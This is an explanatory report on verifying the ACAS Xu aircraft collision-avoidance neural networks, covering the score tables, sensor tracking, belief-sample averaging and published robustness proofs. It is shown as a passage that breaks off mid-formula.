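# Verifying ACAS Xu Collision-Avoidance Networks When Sensors and State Estimates Can Be Wrong

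## What is ACAS Xu, and which networks have been verified?

ACAS Xu (Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu) tracks traffic near an unmanned aircraft and, when a collision threatens, recommends a manoeuvre to the aircraft or its remote pilot. It chooses the manoeuvre using very large tables of scores, and researchers have compressed early versions of those tables into small neural networks. These networks became one of the first test cases for neural network verification, which means mathematically proving how a network behaves on every input in some range.

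Many of the proofs assume that the network receives the true position and motion of the other aircraft, which no sensor can measure exactly. The literature uses the name ACAS Xu for several quite different systems, and how useful a proof is when measurements can be wrong depends partly on which system it describes.

### Avoiding a collision in the last minute

Flight planning and air traffic control keep most aircraft apart. Collision avoidance is the last layer of protection, and *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes it as most active in the final minute before an impending collision. The aircraft that carries the system is the ownship, and the aircraft it must avoid is the intruder. The system chooses an advisory once a second. The ACAS Xu networks choose among five: clear of conflict (no avoidance needed), weak left and weak right (turn at 1.5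 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (turn at 3 degrees per second).

The event to rule out is a near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically. Katz, Moss and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in ten NMACs end in a collision. But the definition doesn't depend on the shape of either aircraft, so a simulation or proof can treat both as points.

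A system that advised a turn for every distant aircraft would have few NMACs, but pilots would stop trusting and using it because it alerted needlessly. The designers of ACAS X therefore built a trade-off between safety and nuisance alerts into the scores.

### The ACAS X family and its standards

Large airliners today carry TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), which projects both aircraft forward in straight lines and applies hand-written if-then rules. These rules are hard to adapt to denser traffic or new kinds of aircraft, and around 2010 the US Federal Aviation Administration began to support a successor, ACAS X. Its variants share a common design. ACAS Xa is for airliners, ACAS Xo for special procedures such as operations on closely spaced runways, ACAS Xu for unmanned aircraft, ACAS sXu for small drones and ACAS Xr for helicopters. ACAS Xr is the newest, and EUROCAE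 released a draft of its standard for comment in *Open Consultation for ED-354* (2026).

ACAS Xu has had a finished standard since December 2020. The American edition, RTCA's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020), numbered DO-386, is 1,935 pages long. EUROCAE (2020), the European standards body, published its counterpart, ED-275, under the same title. The standard specifies the algorithms in detail in the Julia programming language. A surveillance and tracking module (STM) estimates the position and motion of nearby aircraft from sensor reports, and a threat resolution module (TRM) uses those estimates to select an advisory.

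The standardised system does much more than the networks in the verification literature. It issues vertical as well as horizontal advisories, coordinates manoeuvres with other equipped aircraft, handles several intruders at once, and gives guidance for staying well clear of traffic before an encounter becomes dangerous.

### How the score table is made

ACAS X looks up a score for each advisory in the current situation and picks the advisory with the best score. Its designers compute the scores beforehand by treating an encounter as a Markov decision process, a model of repeated decisions whose results depend partly on chance. The model has a set of states $s$ (the possible arrangements of the two aircraft), a set of actions $a$ (the advisories), a probability $T(s' \mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ one step later, and a reward $R(s,a)$. The rewards are mostly penalties,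 large for a collision state and smaller for issuing an alert, strengthening it or reversing its direction.

Dynamic programming then fills in the table, working backwards from the moment of a possible collision. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, start with every score $Q(s,a)$ at zero and repeat the Bellman update:

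$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The score of an advisory is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the states it may lead to, assuming the system chooses the best advisory $a'$ from then on. The discount factor $\gamma$ gives later rewards less weight, so the repeated updates converge to fixed values. In the simplified system that Julian and Kochenderfer built, each aircraft's turn rate takes its middle value with probability one half and each extreme with probability one quarter. Each sum therefore covers nine combinations of the two aircraft's turn rates.

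The probabilities in this calculation describe how the aircraft may move next, and the update treats $s$ as known exactly. ACAS X accounts for measurement uncertainty only later, when the TRM looks up the scores and averages them over several possible states.

For the horizontal logic a state consists of seven quantities, which are the inputs to the score table:

- range $\rho$, the distance from ownship to intruder;
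- bearing $\theta$, the direction of the intruder measured from the ownship's heading;
- relative heading $\psi$, the direction in which the intruder flies, measured the same way;
- the ownship's speed;
- the intruder's speed;
- $\tau$, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation;
- the previous advisory.

The first five variables describe the encounter as seen from above. The countdown $\tau$ alone represents the vertical situation, because turning left or right cannot change it. This keeps the table small enough to compute. Including the previous advisory lets the designers penalise switching from one advisory to another.

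### From a 2 GB table to small networks

Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, report that dynamic programming produced a horizontal table of hundreds of gigabytes. Using fewer grid points where scores change smoothly cut it by a factor of 180. That left 120 million states with five scores each, or 600 million numbers, which fill a little over 2 GB. Ordinary computers handle this easily, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, so the researchers wanted something under 120 MB for older certified avionics.

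A neural network can stand in for the table because it is a formula that produces approximately the same scores. It takes in the state variables as a list of numbers $x_0$ and passes them through a series of hidden layers, each of which computes

$$x_{i+1} = \max(0,\; W_i x_i + b_i)$$

where training sets the weights $W_i$ and offsets $b_i$. A last layer without the $\max$ outputs one score per advisory. Only the weights and offsets need storing.

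In many states the best and second-best advisories have nearly equal scores, so a small numerical error can swap them. When training the network, Julian and colleagues therefore penalised errors more heavily if they lowered the score of the best advisory or raised the score of another. The network reproduced the table's turn advisories 90 to 94 per cent of the time with this penalty, compared with 72 to 74 per cent with ordinary squared error.

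Their single large network, with all seven quantities as inputs, needed only 2.4 MB but took 50 times as long to evaluate as a table lookup, a serious problem when 30 intruders may require hundreds of evaluations within one second. They replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of $\tau$. The previous advisory and $\tau$ select the one network that runs, so each network takes only the other five quantities as inputs. In 10 million simulated encounters with sensor noise, the final set of networks had an NMAC probability of $1.451 \times 10^{-4}$, against $1.472 \times 10^{-4}$ for the table. The networks reversed the direction of turns slightly more often than the table did.

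That is a good result for a compression method. But the networks are continuous functions with infinitely many inputs, so even 10 million encounters leave some inputs untested, which is why researchers are interested in proof.

### Four sets of networks, and a product that is none of them

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, introduced a proof method for neural networks and tried it on 45 networks that compress an early ACAS Xu horizontal table. These prototype networks are the ones that most papers mean by "the ACAS Xu networks". They have 50 units in each hidden layer, where Julian and colleagues describe 45, and their scores are costs, so the lowest marks the best advisory. (In the 2018 paper and in the Bellman update above, the highest is best.)

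Julian and Kochenderfer later built two open-source systems, HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, because parts of the ACAS X family were still under development and not public. They call both systems "notional". HorizontalCAS issues the same five turn advisories as the prototype networks. VerticalCAS, modelled on ACAS Xa, issues nine climb and descent advisories. In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues trained another set of networks for small drones, using an early ACAS sXu table.

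| | Prototype networks | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS | ACAS sXu prototype networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 45 | 40 | 9 | 50 |
| Inputs to each | range, bearing, relative heading, both speeds | range, bearing, relative heading | relative altitude, ownship vertical rate, $\tau$ | intruder's relative position (two coordinates), relative heading, both speeds |
| Hidden layers × units | 6 × 50 | 5 × 25 | 5 × 25 | 5 × 30 |
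| Weights and offsets per network | 13,305 | 2,830 | 2,934 | 4,055 |
| Ownship speed | 100–1,200 ft/s | 200 ft/s only | vertical rate up to 6,000 ft/min, up or down | 100–472 ft/s |
| Intruder speed | 0–1,200 ft/s | 185 ft/s only | level flight only | 0–1,200 ft/s |

The counts of weights and offsets follow from the layer sizes. The speed ranges for the prototype networks come from *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022), which took them from the ranges used in training.

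The speed rows matter most for what follows. HorizontalCAS fixes the ownship's speed at about 118 knots and the intruder's at about 110, which removes two of the five numerical inputs. If an analysis cuts each input into 100 pieces, it has a million boxes to check with three inputs and ten billion with five. Fixing the speeds therefore means far less computation, but a proof about HorizontalCAS covers only one pair of speeds, and the network has no speed input that a measurement error could affect.

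None of these networks is the standardised ACAS Xu. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) describe the certified tables as the exact decision logic used in operation. They object to neural networks because they introduce approximation errors, and compress the tables without loss instead. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes another approach, which keeps the networks but adds a safeguard. A verification tool compares the network with the table box by box, and the aircraft carries the original table entries for the boxes where the two may disagree.

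Proving that a research network avoids collisions, or finding a collision in one, does not establish the same result for the standardised ACAS Xu. The tables differ, the networks only approximate their tables, and the research versions lack the components that handle vertical manoeuvres, several intruders and uncertain measurements. Irfan and colleagues state this plainly and refer readers who want the official sXu table to the standards organisations. The standardised system is supported by hazard analysis, stress testing and large simulation studies, which are substantial evidence but not a proof covering every encounter.

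### What it means to verify a network

Open-loop verification checks a single evaluation of a network. For example, Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved that 42 of the prototype networks never output "clear of conflict" over a stated range of inputs with the intruder directly ahead. Julian and Kochenderfer call such properties "only sanity checks". A turn that is sensible now can still fail to prevent a collision if the next advisory undoes it, or if the aircraft cannot turn fast enough.

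Closed-loop verification analyzes the network together with the motion of the aircraft. The network's advisory changes the ownship's path, the new positions become the next input, and this repeats every second until the aircraft have passed each other or an NMAC has occurred. Collision avoidance is a closed-loop property, and it is much harder to prove than properties of the network alone.

The usual tool is the reachable set, which contains every state the aircraft pair could be in at a given time under the stated assumptions. In HorizontalCAS, for example, the pair might start at a relative heading of 90 degrees with a weak left advisory in effect. Over the next second, the model lets the ownship turn left by 1 to 2 degrees and the intruder turn up to 1 degree either way, so the new relative heading can be anything from 87 to 90 degrees. The possible values of range and bearing spread out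 in the same way. The network may then give different advisories in different parts of the set, and the analysis has to follow each one.

Computing that set exactly is rarely practical, so researchers compute an over-approximation, which contains every reachable state and possibly some unreachable ones. One simple way is to record only the smallest and largest value of each variable. The resulting box includes, for example, the shortest range combined with every heading, even if no flight produces that combination.

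If the enlarged set of states contains no NMAC, then no real trajectory within the assumptions does either, so the system is safe under those assumptions. If the set does contain an NMAC, it may be real or may exist only among the added states, and the analysis alone cannot distinguish the two cases. Allowing for measurement error enlarges the set further, because the analysis must include every advisory the network could give for any reading the sensors could have produced.

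## How do sensor reports become the state that the decision logic uses?

Four of the prototype networks' five inputs describe the intruder, and no single sensor supplies all four directly. In ACAS Xu, the tracking module (STM) estimates them from a stream of imperfect reports before the TRM chooses an advisory.

The second volume of the ACAS Xu standard, EUROCAE's *Minimum Operational Performance Standard (MOPS) for ACAS Xu* (2020), contains the algorithms of both modules, but it has to be bought. *SESAR 2020 TS IRS for ACAS Xa*, by Jošth Adamová, Kubalčík and Boyero Pérez (2019), is free and describes ACAS Xa, the airliner version, in detail. EUROCAE describes ACAS Xu as an extension of ACAS Xa for a wider range of sensors, so the main steps should be the same. The filters, sample counts and settings below are those of ACAS Xa and may differ in ACAS Xu.

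### What each sensor measures

Suppose the intruder is a light aircraft with a transponder, a radio that answers interrogations automatically. The ownship sends an interrogation and calculates the range from the time the reply takes to arrive. It estimates the bearing from differences in the amplitude and phase of the received signal, and reads the altitude from the reply. These measurements give an accurate range but a poor bearing. Temizer, Kochenderfer and colleagues modelled the bearing error with a standard deviation of 10 degrees in *Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aircraft using Markov Decision Processes*. At two nautical miles, a 10-degree error shifts the intruder's estimated position sideways by about 2,100 ft.

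Many aircraft also transmit ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast) messages that report their position and velocity from satellite navigation. Gliders and ultralights may have neither device, in which case the ownship has to find them with radar or a camera.

| Source | What it measures or receives | What the STM still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder reply | straight-line range, bearing, altitude | heading and speed |
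| ADS-B message | latitude, longitude, altitude, velocity | position relative to the ownship |
| Airborne radar | range, rate of change of range, bearing, elevation angle | altitude, speed across the line of sight |
| Camera | bearing, elevation angle, how fast the line of sight turns | range, heading and speed |

With transponder replies alone, the system must infer two of the five network inputs, the intruder's speed and heading, from a series of positions. ADS-B supplies the intruder's velocity directly, but the relative position is then the difference between two satellite fixes, so an error in the ownship's position affects it as much as the same error in the intruder's.

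Radar and cameras can also miss an aircraft, or report one when there is none, for example when they detect a bird. Temizer and colleagues modelled both sensors with a 1 per cent probability of each error.

### Building a track from noisy reports

The STM smooths each stream of reports with a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining predictions with measurements. The filter keeps an estimate of the intruder's state and of how uncertain that estimate is. It projects both forward to the time of the next report, compares the prediction with the measurement, and settles on a value between the two, closer to whichever is more certain. For a single quantity with predicted value $\hat{x}$ and measured value $z$, the new estimate is

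$$\hat{x} + K(z - \hat{x}), \qquad K = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_m^2}$$

where $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_m$ are the standard deviations of the prediction and the measurement. Say the filter predicts a range of 10,000 ft with a standard deviation of 100 ft, and the sensor measures 10,200 ft with a standard deviation of 50 ft. Then $K$ is 0.8, the new estimate is 10,160 ft, and its standard deviation falls to about 45 ft.

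The projection depends on an assumption about how the intruder moves. When an intruder that has been flying straight starts to turn, the predictions go wrong and the estimate lags behind the aircraft for a while. This error points in the same direction from one second to the next, unlike random noise, and it appears just when the encounter is changing.

ACAS Xa tracks altitude separately from horizontal motion. For transponder replies, it runs two horizontal filters in parallel because the bearing measurements are poor. One filter works in east–west and north–south coordinates and supplies the intruder's direction and its speed across the line of sight. The other estimates range and the rate at which it changes. Both are unscented Kalman filters, which can handle measurements, such as range and bearing, that do not depend linearly on position. ADS-B positions go to a separate filter.

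Jošth Adamová and colleagues also describe how the STM handles bad and missing reports. It treats a report as an outlier if the measurement is too many standard deviations from the prediction, given the uncertainties in both. If reports stop arriving, the STM projects the last estimate forward, which is called coasting, and deletes the track if it coasts for too long.

### Matching tracks and choosing one

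The light aircraft now has two tracks, one from transponder replies and one from ADS-B. The STM has to link them to the same aircraft, or the TRM will respond to two intruders instead of one. Katz and colleagues explain that ACAS X matches tracks by the aircraft's identity code when one is available, and otherwise by how close the tracks are to each other. Before each report to the TRM, the STM checks whether it has listed one aircraft as two or merged two aircraft into one.

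Some tracks are false, meaning that they match no real aircraft. Under the 2020 *Proposals for the amendment of Annex 10, Volume IV* from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, false tracks must make up less than 1.2 per cent of established tracks from older Mode A/C transponders and less than 0.1 per cent of those from newer Mode S transponders. The Mode S limit had been one in a million, but a review of the requirements found that figure incorrect.

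The STM then picks one track for each aircraft. In ACAS Xa, it uses the ADS-B track if that track passes certain checks, and the transponder track if not. A switch from one to the other can therefore shift the estimated position abruptly, even when the intruder has flown smoothly. The original concept for ACAS X called instead for filters that would combine all the sources into a single best estimate.

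### Why ADS-B needs an independent check

ADS-B positions are usually more precise, but they come from the intruder's own equipment. If that equipment is wrong, every receiver gets the same wrong position. The messages are also unencrypted, so anyone with a suitable transmitter can broadcast the position of an aircraft that does not exist. Sagetech, an avionics company, lists validating unencrypted ADS-B as one reason an aircraft needs its own interrogator.

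Unintentional faults can also cause problems. Some aircraft with TCAS, the older collision avoidance system, already make limited use of ADS-B, and ICAO attributes some of their false advisories to jumps in the intruder's reported position. Varying processing delays in the avionics caused the jumps.

An interrogation gives the ownship a range that doesn't depend on the intruder's navigation equipment. The STM keeps a short history of paired ADS-B and interrogation estimates, each pair for the same moment, and compares their range, bearing and altitude. If the comparison fails, ACAS X goes back to the transponder track. ICAO allows only validated ADS-B data to contribute to an advisory. According to EUROCAE, ACAS Xu can also use airborne radar for validation. EUROCAE's standard doesn't cover other forms of attack, such as the malicious duplication of aircraft addresses.

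The system could avoid the problem by interrogating every aircraft every second and ignoring ADS-B. But all aircraft and ground radars share the two radio frequencies for interrogations and replies, and these become congested in busy airspace. ADS-B greatly reduces the number of interrogations needed, so ACAS X uses interrogations partly as spot checks.

An ADS-B position that passes the check can still be inaccurate, because the check is limited by the accuracy of the interrogation's own measurements. Interrogation measures bearing poorly, so the check can miss a sideways error in the ADS-B position. Interrogation also provides almost no independent check on altitude, because the ADS-B message and the transponder reply both take altitude from the same source on board the intruder.

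Each aircraft also broadcasts an accuracy category for its position, and ACAS Xa uses the data only if they meet a minimum quality. The STM then assigns category 7 accuracy to every accepted position, even when the aircraft reports a better category. The designers made this change to stop the ADS-B filter from becoming overconfident.

### What the TRM receives

Once a second, the STM sends the TRM a report on the ownship and the relevant intruders. *ACAS Xu Processor Data Handler Manager Software Architecture Design* (Jovic, 2019) shows where this report fits in a NASA simulation of ACAS Xu. The simulator's aircraft states reach the STM either through a sensor model that adds noise or directly, as perfect data. After receiving the STM's report, the TRM issues its own report, also once a second. Supporting software gives the intruders internal numbers from 1 to 30 and converts between data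 rates of one and ten times a second.

The STM's report has the same format whatever sensors the aircraft carries. Michael Castle, an engineer working for the US Federal Aviation Administration, told Rosenkrans for *ACAS X* (2014) that the design should accept even sensors not yet invented.

The STM report describes each intruder by belief samples, a small set of weighted possible states. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) contrasts this with TCAS, whose trackers output only a point estimate. In ACAS X, the samples lie close together when the STM's estimate is more certain and spread out when it is less certain.

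ACAS Xa uses nine samples for the horizontal state and five for the vertical. These numbers fit a standard method that places one sample at the mean and, for each dimension, a pair on opposite sides of it. The horizontal state has four dimensions, two of relative position and two of relative velocity, which makes $2 \times 4 + 1 = 9$ samples. The vertical state has two, relative altitude and vertical rate, which makes five. With this method, the weighted samples reproduce the mean and spread of the filter's estimate, but the true state can lie outside the range they cover.

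The TRM converts the samples from east–west and north–south coordinates into range, bearing and the other inputs to the score table. By default, ACAS Xu calculates the intruder's relative velocity from the ownship's ground speed and track over the ground. EUROCAE describes an optional modification that allows for wind by using airspeed and heading instead, but the validation behind the standard doesn't cover that modification.

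### How belief samples enter the decision

Call the samples $s_1, s_2, \ldots$ and their weights $w_1, w_2, \ldots$, which add up to one. For each advisory $a$, the TRM looks up the score $Q(s_i, a)$ in every sample, interpolating between the grid points of the table. It then averages the scores by weight, and the advisory with the best average wins:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_i w_i\, Q(s_i, a)$$

This method, called the QMDP approximation, applies scores computed for a known state to an uncertain one. The onboard calculation takes little computing power, although nine horizontal samples for each of 30 intruders already require 270 lookups a second.

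The averaged choice can differ from the choice at the mean state, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a single number describes the whole encounter, namely how far to the right of the ownship the intruder will pass if neither aircraft turns. The STM supplies two samples. In the first, with weight 0.8, the intruder passes 3,000 ft to the right. In the second, with weight 0.2, it is on a collision course, so the distance is zero. The mean distance is 2,400 ft. The scores below are invented, but they follow the scale that Castle described to Rosenkrans, with −1 for an NMAC and −0.01 for an alert.

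| State | Weight | Clear of conflict | Weak left | Strong left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes 3,000 ft to the right | 0.8 | **0** | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Collision course | 0.2 | −0.60 | −0.15 | **−0.10** |
| Weighted average of the two | | −0.12 | **−0.038** | −0.06 |
| Mean state, 2,400 ft to the right | | **−0.002** | −0.01 | −0.05 |

At the mean state the intruder passes well clear, so the best advisory is clear of conflict. The average favours weak left, because a one-in-five chance of being on a collision course far outweighs the small penalty for a needless turn. With these numbers, a weight of only about 2 per cent on the collision sample triggers the weak turn, and about 44 per cent triggers the strong one. By contrast, Katz and colleagues note that TCAS withholds its advisory when an intruder's track is highly uncertain.

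Weak left is also not the best advisory for either sample. The system picks it because it averages over the two. If the true sample were known, the system would either do nothing or turn hard.

Before issuing an advisory, the TRM adds penalties that the table leaves out, for example for a turn that would conflict with a coordination message from another equipped aircraft. If there are several intruders, it scores every advisory against each one separately and keeps each advisory's worst score. It then issues the advisory whose worst score is best.

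### Why averaging can favour waiting

The known weakness of QMDP is that it assumes the uncertainty will vanish after the next step. This follows from the way the designers compute the table. If the Bellman update from the previous section replaces $Q(s_i,a)$ in the average, the score of an advisory becomes

$$\sum_i w_i \Big[ R(s_i,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s_i,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \Big]$$

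The maximum is inside both sums, so the calculation picks the best next advisory separately for each possible next state $s'$. A real system can do that only if the state is known by then. If the state is still uncertain, the system has to choose one advisory for all the states that remain possible, which can never do better on average than a separate choice for each. The averaged scores are therefore too optimistic whenever the uncertainty persists.

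This optimism often raises the score for waiting the most. As a second example, suppose the intruder will pass slightly to the left or right of the ownship, with equal weight. Turning away from the side on which it passes scores −0.02, and turning towards that side scores −0.30, so either turn averages −0.16. Waiting scores −0.05 in both samples, because the table's scores are calculated as if the side will be known one second later and the system will then turn the right way. QMDP therefore waits. If the next report doesn't show which side it will be, the best turn still averages −0.16 or slightly worse, and QMDP waits again for the same reason.

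Fresh reports arrive every second or so, so the assumption is often close enough for random errors, but it fits badly with errors that last. Katz and colleagues describe the bearing errors of transponder surveillance as correlated over time, and Temizer and colleagues modelled the altimeter's bias as constant throughout an encounter. A filter can also lag behind a turning aircraft for several seconds.

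QMDP also doesn't account for how a manoeuvre affects later measurements. This matters little with transponders, which reply from any direction. But a camera can't measure range. Turning the ownship is one way to obtain it, because the direction to a nearby aircraft then changes faster than the direction to a distant one. A radar with a limited field of view can lose an intruder if the ownship turns away from it.

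The alternative is to include the uncertainty in planning from the start, by modelling the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process. Temizer and colleagues did this for simplified encounters. With limited sensors, their systems still achieved a low collision risk by manoeuvring somewhat more. But such problems are hard to solve even when small, and Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, estimate that collision avoidance may need as many as 10 million states. Ordinary dynamic programming computed a table for their vertical logic in about ten minutes on a desktop computer. QMDP keeps this speed and still takes some account of uncertainty. Holland and colleagues report that this can make the system significantly more robust.

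### Where the proofs begin

The proofs about the research networks leave out the STM and the averaging. The network receives one point estimate, and the analysis treats it as the truth. The proofs therefore don't cover false tracks, merged aircraft, a filter that lags behind a turn, or a sudden switch from ADS-B to transponder data. Leaving out the averaging can also change the advisory. In the first example above, a network that reproduced the table perfectly would receive the mean state and output clear of conflict, while the TRM would output a left turn.

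Adding a bounded error to the network's inputs closes part of this gap. If the bound is wide enough to include filter lag as well as sensor noise, the analysis covers every point estimate that the STM could supply. But it still considers only the advisories that the network gives for one state at a time. The full system averages over sampled states and can select an advisory that is best for none of them, so the analysis could miss a manoeuvre that the full system would command.

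A designer could run the network once for each belief sample and average the outputs, as the TRM does with the table. A proof about that system would have to consider nine related evaluations of the network together. It would also have to include the filter, because each estimate depends on earlier reports. For a single ADS-B track in ACAS Xa, the horizontal filter stores four estimated values and a symmetric four-by-four matrix of their uncertainties, which has ten distinct entries. The analysis would therefore gain 14 variables. If it divided each variable's range into 100 pieces, the number of boxes to check would grow by a factor of 100 for each variable.

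## What do tests of a network on its own say about noisy inputs?

Most published work on the ACAS Xu networks checks a single evaluation, in which a network turns one set of inputs into one advisory. These open-loop checks can show whether an input error would change the advisory, but only within the region of inputs they cover. They can't rule out a collision, because they don't model what the aircraft do next.

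### Ten properties from 2017

Katz, Barrett and colleagues used their Reluplex method to test ten properties of the prototype networks. Each property gives a range for every input and states what the network must output there. Property 9, for example, concerns the network for a previous advisory of weak right and five seconds until the aircraft lose vertical separation. It covers an intruder ahead and to the right, flying towards the ownship:

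- range from 2,000 to 7,000 ft;
- bearing from 8 to 23 degrees to the right;
- relative heading within 0.6 degrees of directly opposite;
- ownship speed from 100 to 150 ft/s;
- intruder speed from 0 to 150 ft/s.

For all these inputs the network must reverse its earlier turn and output strong left.

Reluplex searches for a counterexample, meaning an input in these ranges that violates the property. The $\max(0,\cdot)$ step in each of the network's 300 hidden units makes this search difficult. If we knew which units output zero, the rest of the network would be a linear formula, and linear programming could settle the question. But 300 units with two cases each have $2^{300}$ combinations, so Reluplex splits a unit into its two cases only when it can't make progress otherwise. For property 9, it took about 28 hours and 227,002 splits, never more than 48 deep, to show that no counterexample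 exists.

This proof covers some measurement error. If the true state and the measured state both lie in the listed ranges, the network outputs strong left for both. For an intruder in the middle of the ranges, 4,500 ft away and 15 degrees to the right, the measured distance could be off by up to 2,500 ft and the bearing by up to 7 degrees, and the proof would still apply. But the listed range for relative heading is only 0.6 degrees wide, and a tracker that infers heading from a series of noisy positions may well be off by more than that.

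The other properties had mixed results. Reluplex timed out on property 7 and found an input that violates property 8, where the network's output differed from its table. It proved property 5, which requires a strong right turn when a nearby intruder approaches from the left. That property covers ranges of 250 to 400 ft with vertical separation lost, so every state in it is already an NMAC.

Boniol and colleagues later checked the same ten properties on the five original ACAS Xu tables, one for each previous advisory. Properties 1, 2, 5 and 7 each fail on at least one table, so a violation doesn't always mean that a network approximates its table poorly. Property 5 fails only when the previous advisory was a right turn. Katz, Barrett and colleagues had tested it only when the previous advisory was clear of conflict, and the table for that case satisfies it too. Property 9 holds on all five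 tables.

The ten properties have since become a standard test for verification tools. Thirteen tools entered the latest annual contest, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026). Its ACAS Xu benchmark applies properties 1 to 4 to all 45 networks and properties 5 to 10 to one network each, which makes 186 instances. The rules cap each benchmark at six hours, or about 116 seconds per instance. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150.

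Two minutes is very short for questions that took Reluplex hours or days, but a faster proof of property 9 still covers the same input ranges. Katz, Barrett and colleagues chose the properties to catch needless turns, inconsistent alerts and strong turns given too early. The ranges don't correspond to the errors of any sensor.

### Local robustness and sensor error

Local robustness is closer to the question of noise. A network is locally robust at an input $x$, for a distance $\delta$, if no input within that distance changes the advisory:

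$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; \text{advisory}(x') = \text{advisory}(x)$$

The subscript $\infty$ means that each input may independently differ by up to $\delta$. If $x$ is the true state and $x'$ the measured one, the property means that the network gives the same advisory as it would with perfect sensors, provided that no input's error exceeds $\delta$. A single $\delta$ for all inputs is a poor model of a transponder, which measures range well and bearing badly, but a tool can just as easily check a different $\delta$ for each input.

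Katz, Barrett and colleagues tested one network at five arbitrary points, with values of $\delta$ from 0.01 to 0.1. At three points, the advisory stayed the same for every value. At the other two, it stayed the same at 0.025 but could change at 0.05.

Robustness has to fail somewhere. Suppose the network switches from clear of conflict to weak left at a range of 10,000 ft, and the measured range can be off by 100 ft. Then the network isn't robust at any range between 9,900 and 10,100 ft. Retraining can move this boundary but can't remove it. Only a network that always gives the same advisory could be robust everywhere, because small steps can connect any two states, and robustness everywhere would mean that no step changes the advisory.

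Some of these failures are harmless. At the boundary between clear of conflict and weak left, the two scores are nearly equal, so either advisory is about as good as the other. The scores are also nearly equal where strong left meets strong right in a head-on encounter, and either turn might work. But if noise makes the system alternate between them from one second to the next, the turns cancel out. Local robustness counts the harmless failures and the dangerous ones equally.

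Global robustness requires something similar for every pair of nearby inputs, instead of only the inputs around one chosen point. To check it, a tool must analyse two copies of the network together, which Katz, Barrett and colleagues managed only for small networks in 2017. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, bound the difference between the two copies layer by layer. This gives tighter bounds than analysing each copy separately and subtracting. They report that the previous best method could handle 15 hidden units, while theirs can handle six layers of 50 units, the size of a prototype ACAS Xu network.

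They also handle the boundary problem by changing the definition so that two nearby inputs must produce the same answer only if the network's confidence is high for both, which it usually isn't near a boundary. This makes sense if a person can review the uncertain cases later, but a collision avoidance system has to choose an advisory every second, including in the cases this definition exempts.

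### How robust are the ACAS sXu networks?

Irfan and colleagues measured local robustness on a much larger scale, using the prototype networks for small drones. They tested 45 of the 50 networks. The other five apply when loss of vertical separation is furthest away, and their training data contain only the "clear of conflict" advisory.

The researchers grouped neighbouring grid points from the table into boxes where the advisory was the same. They then used the verification tool Marabou to search each box for any input where the network gives a different advisory. If Marabou found one, they cut the box into four and tried again, stopping when a piece spanned only 5 per cent of each input's full range. The robust volume is the share of a box in which the network provably gives the expected advisory.

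Checking every box would have taken too long, so they drew a random sample of 36,375, about 1 per cent of the total.

| Robust volume of the 45 networks | |
|---|---|
| Median | 99.66% |
| Mean | 97.68% |
| Networks above 95% | 41 |
| Worst network | 67.03% |

The figures may understate the robust share of the sampled boxes, because a single bad input makes a whole piece count as not robust. A piece spans five per cent of the full range, which is 18 degrees of bearing or 60 ft/s of intruder speed.

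But the boxes leave out the areas where the advisory changes, which is where noise matters most. Each box extends only as far as its outermost grid points, so the gap between two neighbouring points with different advisories belongs to no box. Irfan and colleagues left these gaps deliberately, because robustness is bound to fail at a boundary. The grid has 41 values of bearing, on average 9 degrees apart, so a gap can be almost as wide as the 10-degree standard deviation that Temizer and colleagues used for transponder bearings. If the true state lies just inside a box and the measured state just outside, the test doesn't cover the error.

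The boxes are also small. Each network has more than 810,000 grid points and typically about 71,000 boxes, or roughly a dozen points per box. A box that size can extend in at most three of the five input directions, because extending in four would take at least 16 points. It has no width in the other directions, so the test allows for no error in them.

A median of 99.66 per cent therefore means that the networks seldom behave unexpectedly between grid points with the same advisory. It is not the share of encounters that tolerate a given sensor error. The percentage also weights states by volume, regardless of how often aircraft are in them or how dangerous they are.

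Low robustness doesn't prove that a system is unsafe. Irfan and colleagues found inputs that changed the advisory in every network, but their closed-loop analysis of the same networks, with perfect measurements and one pair of constant speeds, ruled out a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

### When the error follows a probability distribution

Local robustness requires a limit on the error, but real sensor noise often has none. A Gaussian error, for example, can be arbitrarily large, though large errors are rare. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore calculate how likely a network is to give an acceptable output when its inputs follow a Gaussian distribution.

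Their method cuts the input space into boxes. For independent inputs with means $\mu_i$ and standard deviations $\sigma_i$, the probability that the input falls in a box with sides from $a_i$ to $b_i$ is

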